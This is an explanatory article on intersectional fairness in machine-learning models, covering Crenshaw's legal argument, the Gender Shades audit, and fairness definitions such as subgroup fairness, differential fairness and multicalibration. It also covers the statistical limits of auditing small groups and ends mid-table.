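# Intersectional fairness analysis of machine-learning models: why it is hard and which tools exist

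## Why single-attribute checks can miss a disadvantaged group

An intersectional fairness analysis measures how well a machine-learning model works for people who share a combination of characteristics, such as older Hispanic women, and not just for women, older people and Hispanic people separately. These models learn patterns from past records and apply them to new cases, for example to predict which patients will return to hospital, which borrowers will repay, or whether a photographed face is a man's or a woman's. A model can be right most of the time and still be wrong far more often about some people than about others. Auditors usually look for this by comparing men with women, then one race with another, then perhaps the old with the young. A model can pass all of those comparisons and still work badly for, say, the older women of one race.

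A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race, age or disability, for which the law restricts unequal treatment or people consider it unjust. Lists of protected attributes differ. Wang, Maslej and Sikstrom, in *Intersectionality in Mental Health Care*, a tutorial for the fairness-auditing library Fairlearn, point out that in the United States the Fair Housing Act recognises disability and gender identity while the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not, and that class, language and citizenship status affect health but are not protected. A marginal group, such as all women, shares one attribute. The name comes from the margins of a table, which hold the row and column totals. An intersectional group, such as Black women over 80, shares a combination of values on two or more attributes.

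### Crenshaw and the General Motors case

The argument for checking combinations of attributes comes from American employment law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) examined how courts handled three lawsuits brought by Black women. The best known is *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, which a federal district court decided in 1976. Five Black women sued the company over its seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and when it later laid workers off by seniority during a recession, every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job. The plaintiffs argued that the layoffs perpetuated the company's earlier exclusion of Black women.

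The court would not let the plaintiffs sue General Motors as Black women. It found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, even though those women were white. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race suit against the company, which would have defeated their purpose because their complaint was not about race alone. The court said they could allege "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". It feared that recognising Black women as a class would invite new protected groups "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

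The mistake was to judge the sex discrimination claim by white women's jobs, which left out the plaintiffs' own history. Crenshaw does not say that every court made this mistake, and cites a 1980 appeal ruling that the employment title of the Civil Rights Act protects Black women. Her broader claim is that the law had modelled sex discrimination on white women's experience and race discrimination on Black men's, and so protected Black women only as far as their experience matched one or the other.

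In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, another of the three cases, the court held that a Black woman could not represent all women, which left her to prove discrimination with figures on Black women alone. Black women had held between 0 and 2.2% of first-level supervisory posts. The court said that promoting just two Black women would have brought their number up to the expected level, and it declined to find a discriminatory effect. Crenshaw notes that a plaintiff in this position may have too few people to reach statistical significance, whatever the employer did. Anyone who audits a model for a small group has the same problem.

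Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic through an intersection, where a car may come from any direction and the skid marks do not always show which driver caused the injury. Black women may face the same discrimination as white women, the same discrimination as Black men, both at once, or something that is not the sum of the two. Model audits use only part of this argument, and some critics think that comparing numbers between groups is a superficial reading of an argument about how institutions work.

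### Measuring a model group by group

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, use the example of a hospital that wants to give extra care after discharge to patients likely to be readmitted within 30 days. The model gives each patient a risk score between 0 and 1, and the hospital refers everyone whose score reaches some threshold. Suppose it does so for 1,000 patients. A confusion matrix sets the model's decisions against what then happened:

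| | Readmitted | Not readmitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 140 | 120 | 260 |
| Model does not flag the patient | 60 | 680 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of patients who truly have the outcome, is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The selection rate, the share that the model flags, is 260 in 1,000, or 26%. The false negative rate, the share of true cases that the model misses, is 60 in 200, or 30%. The false positive rate, the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags, is 120 in 800, or 15%. A low selection rate in one group may mean that the hospital is withholding care from it, or only that fewer of its members are at risk. The false negative rate is a closer measure of the harm because it counts only patients who did return.

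All of these numbers except the base rate change when the hospital moves its threshold. Two further measures, AUROC and calibration, use the scores themselves. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case. With 200 cases and 800 non-cases there are 160,000 such pairs, and the AUROC is the fraction the model orders correctly, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023) gives the example that if six of ten instances turn out positive, their predicted probability should be 0.6.

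A group's AUROC can miss errors that matter in an audit because it compares the group's members only with each other. If a model gives every woman half her true risk, the order among women and their AUROC stay the same, but a threshold that the hospital applies to both sexes will miss more of the women who need care. A calibration check would reveal the error.

Disaggregated evaluation means computing such measures separately for each group. The standard procedure, as Herlihy and colleagues describe it, is to split the evaluation data by group and calculate the metric on each part as if the others did not exist. Nothing in the procedure restricts it to marginal groups, but an auditor who stops there sees only averages. If a share $w$ of the women belong to race A and the rest to race B, then

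$$\text{rate}_{\text{women}} = w \cdot \text{rate}_{\text{A women}} + (1-w)\cdot \text{rate}_{\text{B women}}$$

The same formula holds for the false negative rate, with $w$ as race A's share of the women who are true cases. In both cases, a high rate among women of one race can offset a low rate among women of the other.

### A model that passes both checks

Suppose a model screens 400 applicants, 100 from each combination of two races and two sexes, and selects every man of race A, every woman of race B and nobody else.

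| Selected | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Race B | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model can accept 50% of men and 50% of women, and 50% of each of two races, while rejecting every woman of race A and every man of race B. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) constructed this case in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They named the problem, in which a model looks fair on each attribute but treats some combination of them badly, fairness gerrymandering, by analogy with drawing electoral boundaries to fix a result.

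Comparing error rates by sex or race alone can miss the disadvantage too. Suppose half the people in each combination of sex and race deserve selection. The model misses every deserving woman of race A, a false negative rate of 100%, but no deserving man of race A. The pattern is reversed for race B, so the false negative rate is still 50% for each sex and each race. The false positive rates cancel in the same way.

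Milder versions are easy to build from any starting point. Moving ten selections from women of race A to men of race A, and ten from men of race B to women of race B, leaves the totals for each race and each sex unchanged. No check of race or sex alone can detect the change, however large the dataset. Such patterns can also arise unintentionally. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data.

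### Gender Shades

Single-attribute results can mislead even when the differences between subgroups in a real model don't cancel out so neatly. The historical example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which audited commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++. The three services guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female.

Existing test sets were of little use for the purpose. One government benchmark, IJB-A, had 500 people, of whom 4.4% were darker-skinned women: about 22 individuals. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for the contrast in skin colour and for the number of women in parliament. A dermatologist gave the definitive rating of each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick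 scale of skin type, and the audit treated types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Each of the four combinations of skin type and sex held some 270 people or more. In April and May 2017 the three services got the following percentages wrong:

| Error rate (%) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
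| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

(The paper labels these figures one minus the positive predictive value, but its counts add up only if they are the share of each group that the service misclassified.)

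Unlike in the invented example, the single-attribute checks did show disparities here, since all three services did worse on women and worse on darker skin. But the checks were misleading about the size of the problem and, for Face++, about which group it affected. Nearly all of Face++'s errors on darker-skinned faces were on women. Its error rate was 16.5% on darker skin overall but only 0.7% on darker-skinned men, its best result for any of the four combinations of gender and skin tone. The overall rate therefore wrongly suggests a difficulty with dark faces in general. Across the three services, darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark and more than 60% of the mistakes.

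Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone because the darker faces came mostly from African parliaments, whose photographs might have been worse. The South African portraits were consistent, and the members included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. Darker-skinned women again had the highest error rates, at 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, and no other group exceeded 5.7%. This is fairly good evidence that image quality does not explain the disparity. However, the subset included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, too few to put much weight on their 0% error rates. The result also does not establish that skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be associated with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that the vendors' training data lacked.

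Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three vendors had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Error on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, more than for any other group, and overall error had also fallen, by 5.72 to 8.3 points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did much worse on this group. Amazon misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, against an overall error rate of 8.66%, and Kairos misclassified 22.50%, against 6.60% overall.

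Publicity probably helped improve the products, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these faces in 2017, so we cannot tell how fast a vendor improved without being named. Raji and Buolamwini also reused the original portraits, and gains on posed official photographs may not carry over to other images.

### Four difficulties

Gender Shades had two attributes with two values each, and Buolamwini and Gebru could seek out the people they needed. An auditor who works with existing records and more attributes has a harder task. Some groups have too few records. Of the 5,000 diabetes patients in one test set that Herlihy and colleagues use, 6 are Hispanic women over 80. The number of groups also grows quickly, much as the General Motors court feared. Kearns and colleagues count $2^d$ groups for $d$ protected attributes, or 1,024 for ten, and among that many, some will look badly served by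 chance alone. Even a real gap can be hard to interpret, because it may reflect a different base rate, the sum of a sex gap and a race gap, or something particular to the combination. The categories are also open to dispute. Buolamwini and Gebru rated skin type partly because racial labels vary between countries, and for sex they had to accept the two values that the vendors offered.

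## Definitions of fairness across many groups at once

An audit of many groups produces a long list of selection rates or error rates. Several definitions of fairness reduce this list to a single verdict on whether the model passes. They differ mainly in how they treat small groups, and the same model can pass under one definition and fail badly under another.

Suppose a lender's model approves 25% of all applicants, who fall into three intersectional groups:

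| Group | Share of applicants | Approval rate | Distance from the overall 25% | Distance × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 5 points | 0.030 |
| B | 30% | 20% | 5 points | 0.015 |
| C | 10% | 10% | 15 points | 0.015 |

### The largest gap or ratio

The simplest definition compares only the best- and worst-treated groups. If $r_g$ is the rate in group $g$,

$$\text{gap} = \max_g r_g - \min_g r_g \qquad\qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{\min_g r_g}{\max_g r_g}$$

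The lender's gap is 20 percentage points and its ratio is one third, where a ratio of 1 would mean equal rates. Gohar and Cheng list the ratio as max-min fairness and note that it works with any performance measure, including AUROC. Pairs of rates with the same gap can have very different ratios. Rates of 2% and 1% are one percentage point apart, as are rates of 51% and 50%, but the ratio is 0.5 for the first pair and 0.98 for the second.

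Neither formula accounts for group size. This is attractive in principle, but it means that one decision about a very small group can change the result sharply. Suppose the lender's data also included a fourth group with a single applicant. If the model approved that person, the group's rate would be 100% and the gap would jump to 90 points. If the model refused, the rate would be 0%, the gap would be 30 points and the ratio would fall to zero. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) make the same point about accuracy in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, since accuracy for a group of one can only be 0 or 1. The gap also becomes less useful for comparing models when there are many attributes. In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, Molina and Loiseau (2022) expect it to be close to 1 (100 points) most of the time in that case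 if the models were not designed to be fair.

### Subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues proposed multiplying each group's distance from the average by the group's share of the population. With $w_g$ for the share and $r$ for the overall rate, a model satisfies subgroup fairness at level $\gamma$ if

$$w_g\,|r_g - r| \le \gamma \quad \text{for every group } g \text{ in a chosen collection}$$

A smaller $\gamma$ is stricter, and 0.03 is the smallest value at which the lender's model passes. Group C's approval rate is furthest from the average, but group A, which has the highest approval rate, determines this value because it is six times as large as group C.

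The definition detects the gerrymandered model that selects only the men of race A and the women of race B. Women of race A are a quarter of the applicants, and their selection rate is 50 percentage points below the average, so their weighted gap is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. An auditor more concerned with false alarms replaces the selection rate with the false positive rate, and the weight becomes the share of the population who are non-cases in the group.

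The auditor has to choose the collection in advance. According to Kearns and colleagues, no imperfect model could be fair to every possible set of people, since one such set consists of exactly the people it got wrong. They therefore restrict the collection to groups defined by simple rules on the protected attributes, such as all combinations of attribute values. Even then, finding the worst group in a large collection is computationally hard in the worst case. The collection should also include larger groups. If two groups each make up 10% of applicants and sit 10 points below the average, each has a weighted gap of 0.01, but the combined group has a gap of 0.02.

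Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, give the weighted gap a more concrete reading. They prove that

$$\bigl|P(g \mid \text{selected}) - P(g \mid \text{rejected})\bigr| = \frac{w_g\,|r_g - r|}{r(1-r)}$$

In the gerrymandered example, women of race A make up none of the selected and half of the rejected. The difference is 0.5, which is their weighted gap of 0.125 divided by 0.25. The denominator is the same for every group, so the group with the largest weighted gap is also the one whose share of the selected differs most from its share of the rejected.

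The test protects small minorities poorly because it weights each group's gap by the group's share of the population. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that selects 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is half the population, its weighted gap is 0.175. The gap falls to 0.063 if the minority is a tenth of the population and to 0.007 if it is a hundredth, although the selection rates stay the same. A group whose share is no larger than $\gamma$ cannot fail the test, because two rates never differ by more than 1. In a country of 60 million people, $\gamma = 0.01$ would leave a minority of 600,000 without protection.

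Molina and Loiseau construct a case in which nearly everyone's treatment changes but the weighted measure does not. One group with 1% of the population is always selected, and 990 other groups have 0.1% each. In one version, the model selects half of every small group, so each is half a percentage point from the overall rate of 50.5%. In the other, it selects everyone in half of the small groups and nobody in the rest, so each is about 50 percentage points from the overall rate. The largest weighted gap is 0.00495 in both versions because it comes from the 1% group. An auditor could still notice the difference if the collection included a larger group in which the excluded people were concentrated.

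### Differential fairness

Foulds and colleagues drop the weight and bound ratios. A model is differentially fair at level $\varepsilon$ if, for every pair of groups $g$ and $h$ and every possible outcome $y$,

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P(y \mid g)}{P(y \mid h)} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

The definition starts from the 80% rule in American employment regulations, under which there is evidence of adverse impact if a disadvantaged group's selection rate is less than 0.8 of an advantaged group's. That threshold corresponds to $\varepsilon = \ln(1/0.8)$, or about 0.22, and equal rates give $\varepsilon = 0$. The lender's approval rates of 30%, 20% and 10% have a largest ratio of 3, and its refusal rates of 70%, 80% and 90% have a largest ratio of 1.29. $\varepsilon$ is the logarithm of the larger ratio, so here it is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

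Because refusals count as well as approvals, the rarer outcome often determines $\varepsilon$. In one of the paper's examples, an employer hires everyone who scores at least 10.5 on a test. Scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 10 in one group and 12 in the other. The employer hires 31% of the lower-scoring group and 93% of the higher-scoring group, a ratio of 3. But it rejects 69% and 7%, a ratio of more than 10, so $\varepsilon$ is about 2.34.

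A limit on the intersections automatically covers the single attributes, because the rate for all women averages the rates of the groups of women and cannot lie outside their range. Foulds and colleagues illustrate this with university admissions figures, adapted from medical data:

| Admitted | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) | 88% |
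| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 72% |
| Both races | 78% | 83% | |

Gender A does better within each race but worse overall, because more of its applicants are of race 2. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The value of $\varepsilon$ is 0.23 for gender alone, 0.87 for race alone and 1.51 for the four intersections, so the measured disparity is largest for the intersections even though the gender gap changes direction.

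The definition breaks down when a group has a rate of zero. If the lender refused everyone in group C, the ratio would be infinite however small the group. The usual fix, smoothing, adds a constant $c$ to the count of each outcome. Consider a group of 6 with no approvals and another of 100 with 30. With $c = 1$, the small group's approval rate becomes 1/8 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.89. With $c = 0.1$, its rate becomes 0.1/6.2 and $\varepsilon$ is 2.92. The data cannot be used to determine which value of $c$ is right. Molina and Loiseau tested smoothing on census data with eight attributes and found that, at 2,000 records, the estimate barely changed when the true unfairness did. A group with no records gets an estimated rate of 50%, whatever its true rate. In the lender's data, such a group would appear to be the best treated and would raise the worst ratio from 3 to about 5, even if the model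 refused all its members.

The more basic dispute is whether equal outcomes are the right goal. If fewer members of one group can repay a loan, equal approval rates mean approving people who will default or refusing people who would repay. Foulds and colleagues reply that poverty and discrimination often cause such differences, so a model that reproduces them perpetuates the injustice. They argue for parity on the assumption that potential does not differ much between groups, and offer two variants for cases where that assumption is doubtful. One applies the limit separately within each level of a legitimate factor, such as the department to which a student applies. The other, bias amplification, subtracts the $\varepsilon$ of the recorded outcomes from the $\varepsilon$ of the model to measure only the bias the model adds. Other researchers have extended the ratio to error rates, which avoids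 part of the dispute by comparing only people who had the same outcome.

On real data, a classifier can also improve much more on subgroup fairness than on differential fairness. Foulds and colleagues trained classifiers on census records. An ordinary classifier had a largest weighted gap of 0.040 and an $\varepsilon$ of 2.12, which corresponds to a worst ratio of about 8. Training it to satisfy subgroup fairness as closely as possible cut the weighted gap by more than half, to 0.017, but the worst ratio was still about 6. Training for differential fairness reduced the ratio to 5 and the weighted gap to 0.003, but accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.1%.

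### Multicalibration

Many clinical models give a doctor a risk score and leave the decision open. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, ask that the scores mean the same thing in every group. Let $x_i$ be the score for person $i$ and $p_i$ that person's true risk. The model is calibrated for group $g$, to within a tolerance $\alpha$, if for each score $v$

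$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p_i \mid i \in g,\ x_i = v\,] - v\,\bigr| \le \alpha$$

with an allowance for a fraction $\alpha$ of the group's members to fall outside the rule. A multicalibrated model satisfies this for every group in a collection at once.

Suppose half of a group is certain to have the outcome and the other half is certain not to. A model that gives everyone a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole. But it fails if the collection includes the two halves, because scores should be near 1 in one half and near 0 in the other. Groups in the collection may overlap and need not involve protected attributes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest, for example, every group that a combination of four attributes can describe.

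Multicalibration needs a minimum group size, because one has to measure the average outcome among the members who share a score. The number of groups matters much less. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a bound on the number of records their training algorithm needs. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles it. Halving the smallest group's share multiplies the bound by 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45.

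A model that predicted everyone's true risk exactly would be multicalibrated for any collection of groups, so the definition never penalises accurate prediction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that an auditor can make an existing model multicalibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. Requiring equal selection rates across groups does not guarantee that accuracy is preserved.

A multicalibrated model can still have very unequal error rates across groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But predicting rain whenever the chance is above 50% would be wrong on every dry day in A and every wet day in B. They conclude that unequal error rates do not necessarily indicate discrimination, because nobody could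 have told A's dry days from its wet ones in advance. They also give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews, where lowering one group's predictions to equalise errors would be wrong. This is a good argument about forecasts, but a hospital with a fixed referral threshold may still miss most of the true cases in a low-risk group, even when its scores pass every calibration check.

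The definition also does not address unfair data. If past discrimination lowered a group's salaries, a calibrated model will correctly predict that the group will miss more repayments, and the lender will refuse more of the group's members. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say their method targets only the discrimination that arises while a model learns from its data.

### Inferring intersectional gaps from single attributes

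Each of these definitions needs a rate for every group, including groups that hardly appear in the data. Single-attribute rates are far easier to estimate, and Molina and Loiseau asked how much one can learn from them about the intersections. They use the logarithm of the same worst-case ratio as differential fairness.

In one situation, the ratio between the selection rates of the best- and worst-treated groups equals the product of the ratios for sex and race taken separately. Suppose a model selects 36% of the men and 24% of the women of race A, and 18% of the men and 12% of the women of race B, with 100 applicants in each group. Men's overall rate is 1.5 times women's (27% against 18%), and race A's is twice race B's (30% against 15%). Multiplying the two ratios gives 3, which is also the ratio between the rates for men of race A (36%) and women of race B (12%). The natural logarithms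 of the two ratios, 0.41 and 0.69, add up to 1.10, the logarithm of 3.

The calculation works because sex and race are independent both among the applicants and among the people the model selects. Of the 90 selected, 60% are men, two thirds are of race A, and 40% are men of race A, which is the product of the first two shares. Molina and Loiseau concede that real data almost never meet such conditions. If the attributes must also be independent among the people the model rejects, a yes-or-no decision can meet the conditions only when at most one of the attributes is associated with the decision.

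A model can select people at equal rates across each attribute and still treat intersectional groups unequally, even if the attributes are independent among applicants. Molina and Loiseau give an example with two independent attributes and four equal groups, in which the model selects 75% of two groups and 25% of the other two, so that every single-attribute rate is 50%. The single-attribute disparities add up to zero, but the highest group selection rate is three times the lowest.

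For the general case they prove a bound with a correction for dependence, and they relax the definition to make this possible. Draw one of the model's decisions at random, then draw two people independently from those who received it, and compare how often their two groups receive that decision. The model is "probably intersectionally fair" at level $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ if the logarithm of the ratio exceeds $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at most $\delta$. Any model satisfies this with

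$$\varepsilon = \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,s^*}{\sqrt{\delta}} + \max_y \sum_k u_k(y)$$

where $u_k(y)$ is the largest log ratio for outcome $y$ between two values of attribute $k$ alone. The quantity $s^*$ measures how unevenly the frequencies of combinations depart from what the separate frequencies predict, both in the whole population and among people who received the same decision. It is zero under full independence, and the error in estimating it depends on the total number of records, not on the number in each group.

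The bound is correct but usually very loose. In the example with rates of 75% and 25%, $s^*$ is about 0.48, and for $\delta = 0.1$ the formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.25. This guarantees only that at most a tenth of comparisons exceed a ratio of 70, although no ratio in the example exceeds 3. Molina and Loiseau call their bounds "not very effective". On 1990 US census data, the sum of single-attribute results without the correction was more useful and came reasonably close to the true value on average. Molina and Loiseau improved this estimate by merging attributes wherever the data allowed, for instance by treating sex and race as one attribute with four values. Both versions can miss gerrymandering among attributes that the auditor has not merged.

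### Three requirements for a definition

Himmelreich and colleagues set out three requirements that any intersectional definition should meet, and they argue that some of the existing ones do not.

The first criterion, called minimal justice, is that the standard should not be lower for some groups than for others, least of all for groups that already face discrimination. Subgroup fairness does not meet this criterion, because it allows a group a tenth the size of another to have a gap ten times as large. The largest-gap definition and differential fairness meet it because they apply the same limit to every group.

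Consistent conceptualisation requires a formula to express one idea of fairness throughout. Most definitions express equality. Himmelreich and colleagues object that Molina and Loiseau's relaxed definition expresses equality with an exemption, because it lets a small number of people face disparities of any size. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a population of 100,000, a variant that compares each group with the average allows an expected 1,000 people to face such disparities. Molina and Loiseau defend the exemption by arguing that guaranteeing fairness for groups a company will almost never encounter could greatly reduce accuracy, and that it may be possible to compensate the few people affected.

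A fairness definition is incentive compatible if nobody can improve the result by collecting less data or by making predictions they know to be wrong. Requiring equal selection rates fails the second condition. If a hospital knew exactly which patients would return, and these were 20% of one group and 10% of another, it could equalise its referral rates only by referring people who did not need care or passing over people who did.

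Subgroup fairness fails the first part, as the paper's example shows. A model is right for 15% of a group and 85% of people overall, a gap of 0.70. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the gap weighted by the group's share is 0.007, and the model passes a limit of 0.05. If the auditor then collects more records until the group makes up 20%, and the model does no better, the weighted gap rises to 0.14 (misprinted as 0.014 in the paper) and the model fails.

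Himmelreich and colleagues also tried this on standard datasets by retraining models on growing fractions of the data. In two of the four datasets they show, every small group's weighted gap rose when only that group's data grew. In the other two, nearly every small group's gap rose, at least at first. When the whole dataset grew in proportion, the weighted gap stayed level or fell. So the problem arises when someone deliberately seeks out more members of a small group, as a careful auditor would.

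This objection has a fairly simple remedy. Kearns and colleagues weight the gap by the group's share of the population from which the data come, so an auditor who oversamples a group can take that share from a census instead of from the enlarged dataset. The weighted gap then stays at 0.007 however many records the auditor adds. This does not help with minimal justice, however, because the model still passes while it is wrong about 85% of the group.

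Kearns and colleagues weight each group's gap by its share of the data because rates for very small groups cannot be estimated reliably. In a dataset of 10,000 records, a group with a 1% share has 100 members. If its selection rate is near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points (0.05), and multiplying by the share reduces it to 0.0005. For a group with half the records, the weighted standard error is 0.0035. The weighted gap is therefore easy to estimate for every group at once, and Kearns and colleagues prove that a single sufficiently large dataset works for the whole collection of groups. Without the weight, as Foulds and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee depends on the number of records in each group separately.

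But weighting gives the auditor no more information about the small group. The group's weighted gap is precise only because it could never have exceeded 0.01, and its real gap is still uncertain by about 10 points either way. A pass may mean that the model treats the group well, or that the group is too small to affect the result. Himmelreich and colleagues prefer to hold every group to the same standard and express the uncertainty separately. They test whether each group's accuracy reaches a fixed minimum, presuming in one version that it does and in the other that it does not. This standard also replaces equality with sufficiency, the idea that everyone should have enough, so nobody can improve the result by making the model worse for the best-served group.

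### Matching the definition to the purpose

Differential fairness is a natural choice when the decision itself is the benefit, as with a loan or a job, and the auditor believes that past disadvantage explains most of the difference between groups. It suits audits with a few attributes, where every group has enough records that the smoothing constant barely matters. It helps to report the gap in percentage points as well, since a ratio of 3 may mean 30% against 10% or 0.3% against 0.1%.

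Subgroup fairness is better suited to finding unfairness than to certifying that a model is fair. It suits an auditor with a large dataset and many attributes who wants to find the patterns that affect the most people. Foulds and colleagues grant that it could be justified on utilitarian grounds, because reducing unfairness for a large group may do more good in total. Reports of a weighted gap should also give the unweighted gap and the group's size.

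A hospital has the most reason to require multicalibration when it uses the risk score directly, for instance to tell patients how likely they are to need emergency admission. If it also applies a threshold, it needs to compare false negative rates across groups, because a calibrated score can still miss a larger share of cases in some groups than in others. When harm comes from poor performance itself, as with a diagnostic tool that barely works for some patients, a minimum standard for every group is more suitable than a limit on differences between groups, because a tool that worked equally badly for everyone would meet that limit.

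An auditor can use single-attribute data only as a warning of possible unfairness at the intersections. If the separate ratios for sex, race and age multiply to a large number, the auditor has good reason to collect data on the intersections. A small product is weak evidence that the model treats intersectional groups fairly.

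## How quickly the data runs out as attributes are combined

Each attribute an auditor adds splits the same records into more groups. With $n$ yes-or-no attributes there are $2^n$ groups, and attributes with more values increase the total faster. Himmelreich and colleagues count the groups for a modest European list: three yes-or-no attributes such as sexual orientation, gender with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities.

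$$2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 9 \times 12 = 2{,}592$$

The list does not even include age. Four age bands would bring the total to 10,368.

Real groups also differ greatly in size. The diabetes test set that Herlihy and colleagues use has 5,000 patients in 32 groups defined by gender, age band and race or ethnicity, an average of 156 patients per group. It contains 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Eight of the 32 groups have fewer than 10 patients, and nearly half have fewer than 25.

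Even in a larger dataset, the smallest group soon becomes very small as attributes are combined. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) reports group sizes in a US census dataset. The smaller gender group had 9,216 people. Splitting the data by nationality (American or other) as well reduced the smallest group to 963, and adding race reduced it to 5. With all three attributes combined, the median group still had 172 people, so a typical group's size can be a poor guide to the smallest group's.

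### How precise a small group's result can be

Suppose a model is right for 80% of the people in some group, and the auditor has a random sample of $n$ of them. The measured accuracy varies from sample to sample. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance from the true value $p$, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, a distance called the margin of error. If the true value is 80%, a sample of 25 people has a standard error of 8 percentage points and a margin of about 16, so the auditor could easily measure anything from 64% to 96%. With 1,000 people, the margin is 2.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

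The formula is barely usable for the six Hispanic women over 80. With six people, the model's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 17%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 83% or 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would score 100% on about a quarter of such samples.

Comparing two groups is harder still, because both measurements are uncertain. Suppose the model is right for 75% of one group and 80% of another. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and they want an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a difference that exists. These two choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the size of each group:

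$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[\,0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.80 \times 0.20\,\bigr]}{(0.80 - 0.75)^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

If the second group is so large that its accuracy is practically known, the first still needs about 590 people. Detecting a 20-point gap, 60% against 80%, takes only about 80 people per group. With 25 people per group, the auditor could count on noticing a gap only if the model's accuracy were about 44% or lower for one group and 80% for the other. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, uses "no-power zone" for the range in which a group is too small for the data to contradict the assumption that the model is fair.

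The same limit applies to the minimum standard that Himmelreich and colleagues propose. If the test presumes that the model is right for at least 70% of every group, the model fails when its measured accuracy in a group of 1,000 is below 67%. By the same formula, it fails in a group of 25 only if it is right for 13 people (52%) or fewer.

### Measures that use only part of a group

Estimates of a group's false negative rate are less precise than estimates of its accuracy because they use only the true cases. At the rates in the hospital example (20% of patients readmitted, 30% of those missed), a group of 25 patients contains about five true cases, so the margin of error on its false negative rate is about 40 percentage points. Detecting a difference between false negative rates of 30% and 35% in two groups takes about 1,370 true cases, or nearly 6,900 patients, per group. Groups with a lower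 base rate need even more patients.

In a very small group, the error rate may be undefined. If ten patients each have a 20% risk, there is about an 11% chance that none of them is a true case, and the false negative rate is then zero divided by zero. The AUROC can also be undefined, since it needs at least one case and one non-case. Herlihy and colleagues had to define the error of their estimates only over samples in which the measure could be calculated. An auditor who enters a false negative rate of 0% for a group with no cases would make the model look perfect at finding cases, although the group had none to test it on.

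### Gaps that chance creates

Small groups do more than blur a comparison. They also make the largest gap look bigger than it is. Suppose a model is right for exactly 80% of every group, so that it has no disparity of any kind, and an auditor splits the same 800 people by one yes-or-no attribute, then by two, and so on, into groups of equal size:

| Attributes | Groups | People in each | Margin of error | Average gap between best and worst group |
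|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 400 | 4 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 6 points | 6 points |
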